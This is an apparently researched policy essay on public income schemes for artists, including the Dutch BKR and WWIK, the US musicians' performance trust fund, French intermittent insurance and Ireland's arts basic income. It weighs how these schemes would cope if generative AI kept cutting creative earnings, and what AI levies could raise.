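The scheme had no limit on the number of artists. If participation had reached 6,700 at the same cost per artist, spending would have almost doubled to about 250 million guilders by 1990. Frits Niessen, a Labour member of parliament, proposed capping the number without changing the payments. The cabinet instead planned to cut 100 million guilders from the scheme's 131 million by 1986 and add 20 million to the culture ministry's budget for art and architecture, so the field would have lost 80 million.

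Culture Press blames the scheme's bad image more than any real abuse, and it also blames the artists. Many members of the BBK, a visual artists' organisation, rejected any test of quality, while some artists left to form their own group. Protesters threw pies at ministers. The government changed the rules 26 times, mostly to tighten them, but did not win over the public.

Louw de Graaf, the junior minister for social affairs, pointed out that the Netherlands had once employed many miners and cigar makers. When such jobs disappeared, he argued, people trained for them could not insist on being available only for that work. He suggested that artists could teach drawing or guide museum visitors. Ons Erfdeel replied that other people had trained for those jobs. De Graaf's argument applies equally to artists who lose work to AI.

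After 1987 the culture ministry awarded grants on artistic merit. For artists on welfare it proposed an allowance for professional costs, intended for about 300 people, less than a tenth of the number on the BKR four years earlier. Ons Erfdeel reported that artists were giving up their studios and stockpiling materials with their last payments, and predicted that the high quality of Dutch art would be lost. The report dates from the months when the BKR was closing, so it is evidence of what artists feared but not of how many stopped working.

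### The WWIK: a temporary supplement

In 1999 the Netherlands introduced the WIK, an income supplement for artists in all art forms who had too little to live on. Recipients did not have to provide art in return. A revised version, the WWIK, replaced it in 2005. Artists could receive about 70% of the ordinary welfare rate for up to four years within a ten-year period. They did not have to apply for other jobs, and they could earn money until their total income reached 125% of the welfare rate. If that rate was €14,000 a year, an artist would receive €9,800 and could earn another €7,700 before the payment was reduced.

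The WWIK also set a minimum for annual earnings, which rose from €2,800 after the first year to €6,000 after the third. Artists who earned less lost the payment. Income from any job counted, so a musician could meet the minimum by working in a shop.

Nearly 14,000 artists joined one of the two Dutch schemes between 1999 and 2008, according to the official evaluation, *Evaluatie van de Wet werk en inkomen kunstenaars (Wwik)* (IJdens, de Laat-van Amelsfoort and Quanjel, 2010). In 2008 the scheme cost the state €27.4 million, or about €7,400 for each of the 3,690 artists who received money. The average was this low partly because many artists were on the scheme for only part of the year. Administration made up 17% of the cost, because officials had to check each artist's income and professional status every year. Ireland, whose scheme does not test income, spent about 4% on running costs in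 2025.

The evaluators compared what happened to artists after they left the WWIK with what happened to those who left the WIK. The Irish and New York researchers have not yet been able to make a similar comparison of artists after they leave.

| Age | On welfare in 2004 after leaving the WIK | On welfare in 2008 after leaving the WWIK | Able to live from arts work alone after the WWIK |
|---|---|---|---|
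| Twenties | 8% | 1% | 52% |
| Thirties | 17% | 5% | 59% |
| Forties | 29% | 11% | 45% |
| Fifty and over | 44% | 22% | 26% |
| All | 22% | 6% | 50% |

The welfare figures come from official records, and the last column comes from a 2009 telephone survey. Earnings from arts and arts-related work were enough for 62% to live on, and including non-arts work raised the share to 74%. Only about 1% had left the profession permanently.

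The improvement from 22% to 6% overstates what the new rules achieved. Those who left the WWIK were younger, and younger artists rarely end up on welfare. With the same age mix, about 17% of those who left the WIK would have been on welfare, so age explains roughly a third of the difference. The economy was also stronger in the later period. The WIK had started in 1999 with a four-year limit, so many of those who left in 2003 had run out of time, whereas two-thirds of those who left the WWIK had asked to leave, usually because they were earning enough. The evaluation had no control group to account for these differences.

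The results by age matter more for artists who lose an established living. By 2008 almost 70% of new entrants were in their twenties, most of them probably fresh from art school, and the scheme seems to have suited them. Of the over-fifties who had left, 58% either had no earnings or could not live on them. That figure comes from only 39 people, but the welfare records show a similar pattern. A 52-year-old illustrator whose clients have switched to software has more in common with these older artists than with a recent graduate. The minimum earnings rule would also hurt her. Officials deducted professional costs before applying it, so buying equipment for a new line of work could put her below the minimum.

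### Why the WWIK ended despite a good evaluation

The government gave its reasons for the repeal in Tweede Kamer's *Intrekking van de Wet werk en inkomen kunstenaars* (2011), the explanatory memorandum. It accepted that the WWIK had done better than the WIK, but objected that graduates in other fields also struggled to find work and got no special scheme, and that the value of art to society was too narrow a basis for treating artists differently. It argued that the WWIK's effectiveness was irrelevant because the scheme was unnecessary.

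The expected saving from ending the WWIK was small. The government would no longer spend €31 million a year on the scheme, but it expected 65% of an estimated 2,300 recipients to claim ordinary welfare instead, at €14,000 each. That would cost €21 million and leave a saving of €10 million, or under €8 million after municipalities' extra costs for handling the claims. The saving depended on the remaining artists claiming no benefit, because the state would have lost money if all 2,300 had gone on welfare.

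The scheme closed on 1 January 2012. The government had offered existing recipients no transition, and a court then required one, which cost about €2 million extra, according to *Motie van het lid Van der Ham c.s* (2012), a Tweede Kamer motion criticising the omission.

The BKR lasted 38 years and its successors lasted 13, so public income support for artists can last much longer than any trial. But a scheme reserved for artists needs a justification that other low-paid workers will accept, and in the Netherlands good results were not enough.

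### Sound film and the cinema orchestras

Cinemas once hired musicians to accompany silent films. Sound film replaced them with recordings, so one studio session could supply thousands of cinemas. Variety (1928) reported in November that the Loew's chain had dropped musicians and organists from 19 cinemas in and around New York, and that most of them were still looking for work. The musicians' union later put the national loss at about 22,000 jobs, while the studios created only a few hundred. Some of the lost jobs would have disappeared in the Depression anyway.

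The film business was thriving. In July 1929 the general manager of Fox estimated that cinemas were doing 30% more business than the year before, according to *The Birth of the Talkies*, a history of early sound film. As on the stock-image site that Goldberg and Lam studied, customers bought more while the people who used to supply them lost work.

The union's early resistance achieved little. In 1937 its New York branch campaigned against RKO, which ran 28 cinemas in the city, but the campaign collapsed for lack of national support, according to Local 802 AFM. The union had more success with radio. According to Wald's *Timeline of Labor Issues in the U.S. Music Industry*, network affiliates agreed that year to spend an extra $1.5 million annually on live music, but they let the deal lapse after the Justice Department objected to employers having to hire musicians they did not need.

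James Petrillo, who became the union's president in 1940, forbade members to make any records from 1 August 1942. In one week of April 1943 the trade paper Billboard listed no new records for jukeboxes, although a wartime cut of 70% in the supply of shellac, a material used in records, had also reduced production. Decca settled in September 1943, and the last two large companies, RCA Victor and Columbia, followed in November 1944.

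### How the concert fund worked

The companies agreed to pay a royalty on every record they sold, from a quarter of a cent on a 35-cent record (0.7%) to 2.5% on records costing more than $2. The royalties went into a union fund rather than to the musicians who had played on the records. The fund paid other union members standard wages to give free public concerts, to create work for the much larger number of musicians whom recordings had put out of a job.

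The fund raised $4.5 million between 1943 and 1947, which the union shared among its local branches based on their membership, according to the Music Performance Trust Fund (2022), the body that now runs it. In 1947 Congress passed the Taft-Hartley Act, which banned employers from making this kind of payment to a union. Petrillo called a second recording ban in January 1948, and after about 11 months the two sides moved the money into an independent trust.

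The record companies appointed a lawyer, Samuel Rosenbaum, as trustee. He had to keep the union's formula for dividing the money among its 640 branches, and his office expected to send out about 15,000 cheques a month, according to Heinl Radio-Television News Service's *Sam Rosenbaum Takes Over Free Music Project for Petrillo* (1949). Rosenbaum planned to put on more concerts in schools and fewer in hospitals.

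The American Federation of Musicians, Petrillo's union, says the fund was the largest single employer of live musicians in the world. But in the mid-1950s it paid out $2.08 million in a year to 179,000 musicians, an average of $11.60 each, according to figures in Allegro's *Another Take on James Petrillo* (2016). Even if the fund had paid only the 22,000 people who had lost cinema jobs, each would have received about $95 a year, too little to keep a full-time musician in the profession.

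Jay Berliner, a session guitarist, adds in his Allegro article that most recipients earned their living outside music and that many members saw the fund as a way to buy votes for Petrillo. Rosenbaum denied this and said the union had spent the money "as a public service and not a feed bag". Neither was neutral, since Berliner's fellow recording musicians had lost income to the fund and Rosenbaum had long supported the union.

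### Why the fund shrank

In 1951 Petrillo extended the idea to television. Producers had to pay the fund 5% of a programme's budget before hiring any musicians. They could avoid the charge by using recorded library music from abroad, and by 1955 about 80% of the affected programmes did. Unlike the royalty on records, which charged companies for using the technology that displaced musicians, the television payment charged them for hiring musicians. Germany's levy on artists' fees has a mild form of the same weakness, and current proposals for levies on AI companies will have to avoid it.

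The fund also caused conflict among musicians. Recording musicians had gone without studio work for more than three years in the 1940s, but the royalties from their records then paid for other people's concerts. From 1955 the union also sent the fund the $25 that film musicians had received for each film sold to television. Los Angeles musicians sued for $15 million and formed a rival union, which won the right to represent studio musicians in 1958. The new union gave up the 5% payment in exchange for a promise of at least one recording session for every 13 episodes of a programme.

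The old union won the rebels back in 1961 by giving half of the record royalties to the musicians who had made the records. It also began to reduce the companies' contributions to the fund and put wage increases that had gone into the fund back into musicians' pay. The lawsuits ended in a $3.5 million settlement. As a result, money meant for displaced musicians increasingly went to those who still had work.

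The fund was still operating in 2004, when it sponsored 11,000 performances that paid musicians $10 million, or about $900 per performance, according to AFM Local 655's *A Brief History of the Music Performance Fund*. By then it had lasted more than half a century, longer than the BKR, probably in part because it cost taxpayers nothing. But its income came from record sales, which were falling fast.

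### File sharing and the quality of new music

Napster, the first popular service for swapping music files, opened in 1999. US recorded music revenue fell from $14.6 billion that year to about $7 billion in 2010, according to industry figures. Piracy caused part of the fall, but listeners could also now buy single tracks instead of whole albums, and economists disagree about how much of the fall was due to piracy. If musicians and record companies make music mainly for money, a loss this large should have led to fewer good records.

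In *Copyright Protection, Technological Change, and the Quality of New Products* (2012), Waldfogel tested whether the quality of new music fell after file sharing began. He could not judge quality by total sales, because people were copying music they liked without paying for it, so he built three indices of the quality of the music released each year.

The first uses critics' retrospective lists, such as rankings of the best albums of a decade. Waldfogel counted how many albums from each year appeared on the lists, and adjusted for the fact that lists differ in length and cover different periods. The second uses radio airplay and the third uses sales, and both depend on how well music lasts. Stations play songs less as they age, so he separated the effect of age from the effect of the year of release. In simplified form,

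ln s(t, v) = a(t − v) + q(v)

Here s(t, v) is the share of plays in year t that go to songs released in year v, a is the usual effect of a song's age, and q is the quality of the music released in year v. If stations in 2008 played songs from 2003 more than they usually play five-year-old songs, then 2003 was a good year for music.

None of the indices showed a decline after Napster, and the two based on airplay and sales suggested an improvement. These are relative measures, because a list of 100 albums always has 100 albums and a radio station always fills its hours. They can show that 2003 compares well with 1993, but not how much good music there was in total.

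Waldfogel's explanation is that the cost of making and selling music fell along with revenue. Musicians could record on a home computer, sell through online shops and find listeners without a large record company. He and Luis Aguiar reported in *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products* (2018) that new music releases tripled between 2000 and 2008. Because nobody can predict which songs will succeed, as Menger also argues, releasing three times as many produces more hits, including some that a record company would have turned down.

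The Indian film industry shows what can happen when revenue falls without such a drop in costs. Telang and Waldfogel, in *Piracy and New Product Creation* (2014), studied 1985 to 2000, when video recorders and cable television made it easy to watch pirated films. Films earned less, and studios released fewer of them, which audiences rated lower. The music result therefore does not show that artists will keep producing however little they earn.

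### How far file sharing resembles AI

Generative AI also cuts the cost of making art, which seems to favour the optimistic comparison with music, but file sharing still introduced listeners to human musicians whose concerts they might pay to attend. *Supply Responses to Digital Distribution* (Mortimer, Nosko and Sorensen, 2012) found that file sharing reduced album sales but raised concert income for lesser-known artists. A client who generates a logo does not discover a designer in the process, and translators have no concert income to make up for lost work.

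File sharing also cut the price of music without adding any rival works. Releases still increased, but they came from human musicians, who could take advantage of cheaper recording. With generative AI, cheaper production also helps the artist's competitors, including clients who no longer need an artist. Sound film is a better comparison because it gave cinemas a substitute for the musicians they had been paying, although the music audiences heard was still played by people.

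Waldfogel's measures also cover at most about a decade after Napster. Many of the musicians recording in those years had learned their trade before 1999, when the money was better. If low pay discourages people from spending ten years becoming good musicians, the effect on the charts could take more than a decade to appear.

The same measures would be harder to interpret for music made with AI. They rate records by how much critics, radio stations and buyers value them, regardless of who made them. If listeners liked AI-generated songs, the indices could stay level or rise while fewer people earned a living from music or learned to play it. To track human cultural production, researchers would have to separate human-made music from AI-generated music and count musicians as well as songs.

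## How the schemes would behave if creative income kept falling

If paid creative work declined permanently, France's unemployment insurance would stop supporting many performers just after they lost work, because they would no longer reach 507 hours a year. Ireland would keep paying €325 a week, but only to the 2,000 artists who get a place, and only for three years. Paying 10,000 Irish artists would cost about €169 million a year, and the state would probably recover a smaller share of that in tax than it did during the pilot. These conclusions come from applying today's rules to assumed losses.

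### French performers and the threshold

People on annexes 8 and 10 in 2010 had worked an average of 593 hours when they qualified. A fall of about 15% in hours would have put the average claimant below the 507 needed to qualify, and she would have lost her benefit as well as 15% of her wages. The benefit can easily be the larger loss, as it made up more than 60% of the income of the actor with 45 bookings a year.

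Performers differed widely from this average. Those whom Issehnane and Merchaoui classed as having brief careers qualified with 515 hours, so a 2% fall would have excluded them, while those with established careers could have lost 22% of their hours and still qualified. These margins are wider now that intermittents have 12 months to complete their hours instead of 10 or 10.5. The last two columns of the table assume that people work at the same monthly pace over the longer period.

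| Claimants in 2010 | Hours when they qualified | Fall that excludes them | Hours at the same pace over 12 months | Fall that excludes them today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performers with brief careers | 515 | 2% | 589 | 14% |
| All claimants | 593 | 15% | about 690 | 27% |
| Performers with established careers | 653 | 22% | 746 | 32% |

The true margin is probably between the two sets of figures. The cluster just above 507 hours suggests that many intermittents aim for the threshold, so a longer period would not have raised their hours in proportion.

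Losses to AI would also be uneven. A performer who works 600 hours, 120 of them in dubbing studios, would drop to 480 if generated speech replaced all her dubbing, even if theatres hired her as often as before. Musicians who mix concerts with studio sessions are in a similar position. Performers who work only on stage face much less risk.

The scheme protects artists far better against lower pay than against fewer hours. If the actor with 45 bookings received €150 a show instead of €200, she would still qualify with 540 hours, and her daily benefit could not fall below the €44 minimum. Her yearly income would drop from about €23,700 to no less than €19,200, a loss of at most 19%. If she instead had 42 bookings at €200, she would no longer qualify and would eventually lose almost two-thirds of her income.

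Perversely, the insurance fund can gain when performers lose work. When a performer loses one booking but stays above the threshold, the fund pays her about €81 more and collects no contributions on the lost €200. When she falls below it, the fund saves her whole benefit. In 2014 the scheme paid out €1.334 billion, and contributions covered about a quarter of that. If a 15% fall in work had taken a quarter of claimants off the scheme, the fund would have saved about €330 million. It would have lost about €50 million in contributions and paid the remaining claimants perhaps another €50 million for their extra days without work, leaving it some €230 million better off. Anyone judging the scheme by its deficit would have seen an improvement while performers were losing their support.

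Unions and employers could loosen the rules instead. To keep everyone who qualifies today on the scheme after a 15% fall in work, they would have to lower the threshold from 507 hours to about 430 or lengthen the qualifying period to about 14 months. Lengthening the period would be no bigger a change than the one technicians received in 2016. The obstacle is money, as Unédic (2026) forecasts a deficit of €2.3 billion for 2026 and a debt of €61.5 billion at the end of the year. The fund would have had a surplus in 2026 if the state were not taking €4.1 billion of its revenue. Unédic expects surpluses in 2027 and 2028 if the state takes no more, but its board could not agree in July 2026 to raise benefits, so daily payments are staying the same while prices rise.

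### Bills to cover French authors

Illustrators and writers are outside the scheme because nobody employs them. French law classes them as *artistes-auteurs* (artist-authors), along with composers, painters and others who live from sales and royalties. According to a bill before the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, they have the same health, pension and family cover as employees but no unemployment insurance, paid holidays or cover for accidents at work. They pay contributions of about 18% of their income, and publishers, galleries and other clients add 1.1%.

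According to a report to the Assemblée nationale, Pierre Dharréville and Soumya Bourouaha proposed bills in the lower house in 2023 and 2024 to give authors an income between projects, and Monique de Marco proposed one in the upper house. In the version that a left-wing group set out in the Assemblée nationale, an author who loses income would register with France Travail, and the registration date would become her annual review date. To qualify, she might need to have earned the equivalent of 300 hours at the minimum wage in the previous 12 months, which is about €3,600 at roughly €12 an hour.

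This income test suits authors better than a count of hours, since a novelist may work for two years before a publisher pays her anything, but it would still fail artists in a long decline. Suppose an illustrator's income falls from €20,000 to €8,000 one year and to €3,000 the next. She would qualify after the first fall but lose her benefit after the second if officials repeated the test every year. Lower fees would count against her as much as lost commissions, whereas a count of hours would not penalise a performer for lower fees if she kept her hours.

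A parliamentary inquiry into the subject ended in November 2025 with 14 joint recommendations and two rival plans for the benefit. According to the Assemblée nationale, Bourouaha wanted authors to join unemployment insurance, with the whole country sharing the cost. Her fellow rapporteur Camille Galliard-Minier preferred a top-up income from a "personal creation account" that the cultural sector would fund.

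A lasting fall in creative income would favour Bourouaha's plan. For example, in a sector where the average author earns €20,000 and one in ten claims €10,000 a year, the benefit would cost €1,000 per author, or 5% of earnings. If average earnings fell to €15,000 and the share claiming doubled to one in five, the cost would rise to €2,000 per author, or about 13% of earnings. The sector would have to raise its contributions while its earnings were falling. A national fund would spread the same cost across every trade, including those that gain from AI.

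De Marco's bill reached a vote first. It would have given authors a replacement income during periods of research and creation, funded by contributions from clients and authors. The Sénat summary attributes the need for this to the unpredictability of authors' pay, which depends on how well a work sells later and not on the time spent making it. It also reports wide differences among authors, with composers earning an average of €66,000 from their art in 2022 and painters €24,000. The committee that examined the bill did not adopt it, and the full Sénat rejected it on 18 December 2025.

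SAIF (2025), a society that collects royalties for visual artists, supported unemployment insurance for authors. CSDEM (2025), which represents French music publishers, opposed the replacement income. It argued that authors license their works and have no employer, so treating them partly like employees would weaken licensing contracts and the protection of works. It also objected that nobody can measure creative work in hours and that most authors would pay in but be unable to benefit.

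Publishers have an interest in opposing the scheme because they would have to help pay for it, but their last objection still deserves an answer. Most people who pay for any insurance never claim, and that alone is no reason to reject it. But with an income threshold, the lowest-earning authors would pay towards benefits for better-off colleagues and be excluded from those benefits themselves. Excusing anyone below the threshold from the contribution would solve this at little cost, because they earn so little.

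### Ireland's successor scheme

An Irish recipient is much better protected than a French performer when work disappears, because her payment doesn't depend on hours or sales. The government opened applications for the successor to the BIA pilot in April 2026. The new scheme still pays €325 a week and picks recipients by lottery, but applicants must now supply three proofs of professional practice, at least two of them from Irish organisations.

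Artists with very little income can meet this test. According to the Government of Ireland, a tax return showing any income from art counts as proof, and so does spending on a studio or materials. An illustrator could therefore lose most of her clients and still pass the annual check. The rules suit some trades better than others, though. None of the 13 professional bodies whose membership counts as proof is specifically for illustrators, graphic designers or translators. The Irish government's *Basic Income for the Arts Scheme 2026* (2026) also does not accept invoices, which freelancers with many small commissions are most likely to have.

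Under the new scheme, officials reject anyone who uses AI to fill in the application form or generate proofs, but they have no rule on AI-assisted art. A musician who releases songs made largely with an AI generator could therefore qualify on the same terms as one who plays every note. A ban would be hard to enforce because many artists use AI for parts of their work. But if the aim is to protect human skill, the scheme currently relies on applicants to keep practising it.

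More than 10,000 people applied for the 2,000 places, so at least four in five will get nothing from this round. Successful applicants will receive the money for three years and cannot apply for the 2030–2033 round. The government describes this as three years of support in any six, but the dates it gives leave recipients without the payment for more than four years, from late summer 2029 until 2034. This gives more artists a turn, but it removes support from people whose market may still be shrinking.

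The move from the pilot to the new scheme has already left a gap in payments. The Art Newspaper (2026) reported that the pilot's payments had stopped before the government published the new eligibility criteria. The new payments are due to start by the end of 2026, backdated to September, so even a pilot recipient who is selected again will have had no payment for about six months of the year.

Officials' decisions about eligibility have caused more anger than the lottery. *Rollout of Basic Income for arts Scheme described as a 'shambles'* (Loughlin, 2026) reports that officials approved only 780 applicants by mid-October and another 450 in November. Some artists will have to wait until 2027, and rejected applicants have called the process "prejudicial" and "maddening" (The Irish Times, *Some artists will wait until 2027 for basic income funding*, 2026). Baker counts 166 appeals, of which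 officials had refused 150 and were still considering 16. The high refusal rate is weak evidence that the original decisions were right, because applicants had only five working days to appeal and could complain only that officials had not followed the process, not that their evidence should have been enough.

The Irish Times' *Basic income for arts scheme 'causing segregation' and open to abuse* (2026) reports that an artist complained to the culture department about a housemate in the pilot who did not seem to be doing any creative work. Stricter checks now address that complaint by requiring recipients to have evidence for their survey answers, such as proof that they exhibited or recorded what they say they did. This should make the count of finished works more reliable than in the pilot, but it will not make reported hours more reliable, because nobody else can confirm them.

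The successor scheme is less useful as an experiment. Every applicant completed a survey before the draw, which is an improvement on the pilot, but the rules require later surveys only from recipients. If the department doesn't follow the unsuccessful applicants too, nobody will be able to tell how many artists the payment keeps working while AI competition grows. The guidelines also don't list AI among the survey topics.

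### The cost of paying 10,000 artists

Ireland could remove the lottery by paying everyone who qualifies. In 2022 the culture minister told the Irish parliament that the pilot would cost €35 million a year and that its budget could not cover more people (Oireachtas, 2022). The 2027 budget allots €34.4 million for a full year of payments (Casey, 2026, *The Arts Council welcomes funding increase in Budget 2027*). Paying 10,000 artists about €16,900 each would cost €169 million a year, or about €31 per resident.

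The net cost would be lower, because during the pilot the state recovered about 31% of its spending in tax and 6% in welfare savings. At those rates the net cost of 10,000 artists would be about €107 million. In a long decline, artists with less income from elsewhere would pay a lower rate of tax on the €325, or none, so the state would recover less in tax. But more artists would otherwise be claiming unemployment payments, so it would save more on welfare.

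| What the state recovers | Tax | Welfare savings | Net cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the pilot | 31% | 6% | €107 million |
| Half the tax, twice the welfare savings | 16% | 11% | €123 million |
| Half the tax, the same welfare savings | 16% | 6% | €133 million |

The Irish state recovers part of the BIA's cost by reducing artists' welfare payments. For Disability Allowance, it ignores the first €165 a week that a claimant earns and half of anything between €165 and €375. It treats the BIA as earnings, so for a disabled artist with no other income it counts half of €160, which is €80. Her allowance falls by about that much, and she keeps €245 of the €325. If she also earned €100 a week from art, her allowance would fall by €155 instead, so losing that art income would raise her allowance by €75. The BIA alone would not reduce a single carer's allowance, because the state ignores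 the first €625 a week that a single carer earns.

Sharing today's budget among all 10,000 applicants would protect more artists, but each would get about €66 a week instead of the €325 that recipients get now. In the strong version of Throsby's model, an artist who earns €20 an hour outside the arts and nothing from her art could use €66 to replace about three hours of other work a week, compared with about 16 hours for €325.

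### What a pilot of 2,000 people cannot show

Recipients may have taken work from artists who did not receive the payment. One artist wrote to the department that the pilot had made life more precarious for non-recipients and increased the pressure on them to leave the arts. A single letter is weak evidence, and the trial's figures limit how large the effect could have been.

Recipients' weekly hours making work rose by 2.7 over two years, while the control group's fell by 2.6. Suppose that recipients took every extra hour from one of the other 6,206 eligible applicants. Call the hours that each recipient gained from the payment *g*, and the general decline that would have hit everyone anyway *d*. Then

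−d + g = 2.7

−d − (2,000 / 6,206) × g = −2.6

The solution is a gain of about 4.0 hours per recipient and a general decline of about 1.3 hours. Displacement would then explain half of the control group's fall, and the payment would have moved work between artists without adding any. Actual displacement must be some way short of this, since a painter can paint for longer without taking hours from anyone. Competition is most likely for commissions, roles and exhibition places, which the trial did not count separately.

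Paying every artist, as Praxis proposes, would remove this unfairness but not the competition. If there is demand for only a limited number of murals, giving 10,000 artists more time will not increase the number they are paid to paint.

If every eligible artist had a right to the money, newcomers would matter more than in a lottery, because the definition of an artist would set the budget. Each 1,000 extra people would add €17 million a year, and each time officials accepted an artist they would commit about €51,000 over three years. The Dutch BKR, which had no limit on numbers, grew in this way. More than 9,000 people applied to Ireland's scheme in 2022 and more than 10,000 in 2026, although the conditions had become stricter. Publicity, hardship or a growing number of artists could each explain the rise. Ireland has begun to reserve up to 100 places for recent graduates, who need only prove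 that they finished a relevant course. This protects the supply of new artists but comes close to sending the signal that Abbing warns about.

Fees did not change significantly in the pilot, but the pilot covered only a quarter of eligible applicants, at a time when AI tools were weaker. If all artists could afford to refuse badly paid work, clients might once have had to pay more. Now that clients can generate passable illustrations, they have less reason to raise their offers, so refusals could speed up the switch to AI.

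A large scheme could also pay for a lot of art without an audience. Pilot recipients reported finishing 3.9 more works than the control group every six months, and at that rate 10,000 recipients would produce 78,000 extra works a year. Deezer receives more fully AI-generated tracks than that in a single day, so the number of works is no longer a sensible reason to subsidise artists. The payment's value would depend on people wanting to see or hear what humans make, or on the skills artists keep by making it.

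The French scheme almost never funds unwanted art, because performers qualify only when someone hires them. For the same reason, it fails when hiring falls. A government that wants to protect artists from a shrinking market has to accept sometimes paying for work that lacks market demand.

### Who would pay

General taxation funds the Irish scheme. Because the tax base is the whole economy, the money doesn't shrink when clients stop commissioning artists, and €169 million is affordable for a state of Ireland's size. The scheme is politically vulnerable, though, because artists have to compete with other low-paid workers for funding in every budget. The Dutch government closed the WWIK despite a good evaluation. Ireland's three-year terms give artists some protection, but the government can end the scheme between rounds.

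Germany's levy on companies that commission artists has a clear justification, because publishers and galleries profit from self-employed artists much as employers profit from their staff. But businesses can fairly object that it penalises those who still hire people. At the 2027 rate of 5%, a client who commissions a €1,000 illustration pays a €50 levy, while one who uses an image generator pays no levy.

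Germany could extend the levy to what companies spend on generative tools, but this would raise little money because the tools are much cheaper than the work they replace. If a €20 subscription replaces a €1,000 illustration, a 5% levy brings in €1 instead of €50. To make up the difference, Germany would have to raise the rate on human work, charge AI at a much higher rate or increase the federal share of 20%.

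**A levy on AI companies' total revenue** would have a larger base. The case for it is that these companies built their products partly from artists' work, and that their revenue is likely to grow as artists' earnings fall. No other source of money has that second advantage. A similar royalty on records funded free concerts in the United States for decades.

One objection to the levy is that it would require a lot of AI spending. To pay 10,000 Irish artists, a 5% levy would need €3.4 billion of AI sales in Ireland every year, or about €630 per resident. Funding the present 2,000 places would need about €690 million in sales. A larger country would need about the same sales per resident if it supported the same share of its population at the same rate. Most AI spending has nothing to do with art, so a company that uses AI to write software would be subsidising artists, which is hard to defend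 unless the money is meant to compensate them for the use of their work. AI companies would pass some of the cost on to customers, including artists who use the tools. People could also avoid the levy by running free models on their own computers.

France has put more effort into copyright than into a levy. Adami's *Vote transpartisan de la proposition de loi IA au Sénat* (2026) reports that on 8 April 2026 the upper house unanimously passed a bill that would presume AI models had used cultural works. Adami, which collects royalties for performers, argued that this would help them enforce their rights. At present an illustrator who suspects that a company trained a model on her drawings has to prove it, although only the company knows what it used. Under the bill, she would have needed only serious evidence of use, and the company would then have had to show that it had not used her drawings.

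The bill then stalled in the lower house. President Macron's party, Renaissance, proposed more than 100 amendments to the bill's single article. Adami called this flagrant obstruction in *IA : qui veut empêcher la protection des artistes ?* (2026). The bill's sponsors in that house withdrew it without a debate. SAIF, the visual artists' society, said in *Abandon de la PPL Darcos* (2026) that authors were sinking further into insecurity as a result.

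Even if the bill had passed, it would have served a different purpose from an income scheme. Licence fees go to people whose past work AI companies use, probably in proportion to how much they have published. An established illustrator with thousands of drawings online could receive a useful sum and either keep making art or retire. A 25-year-old who has published almost nothing would get very little, although she still has ten years of practice to pay for.
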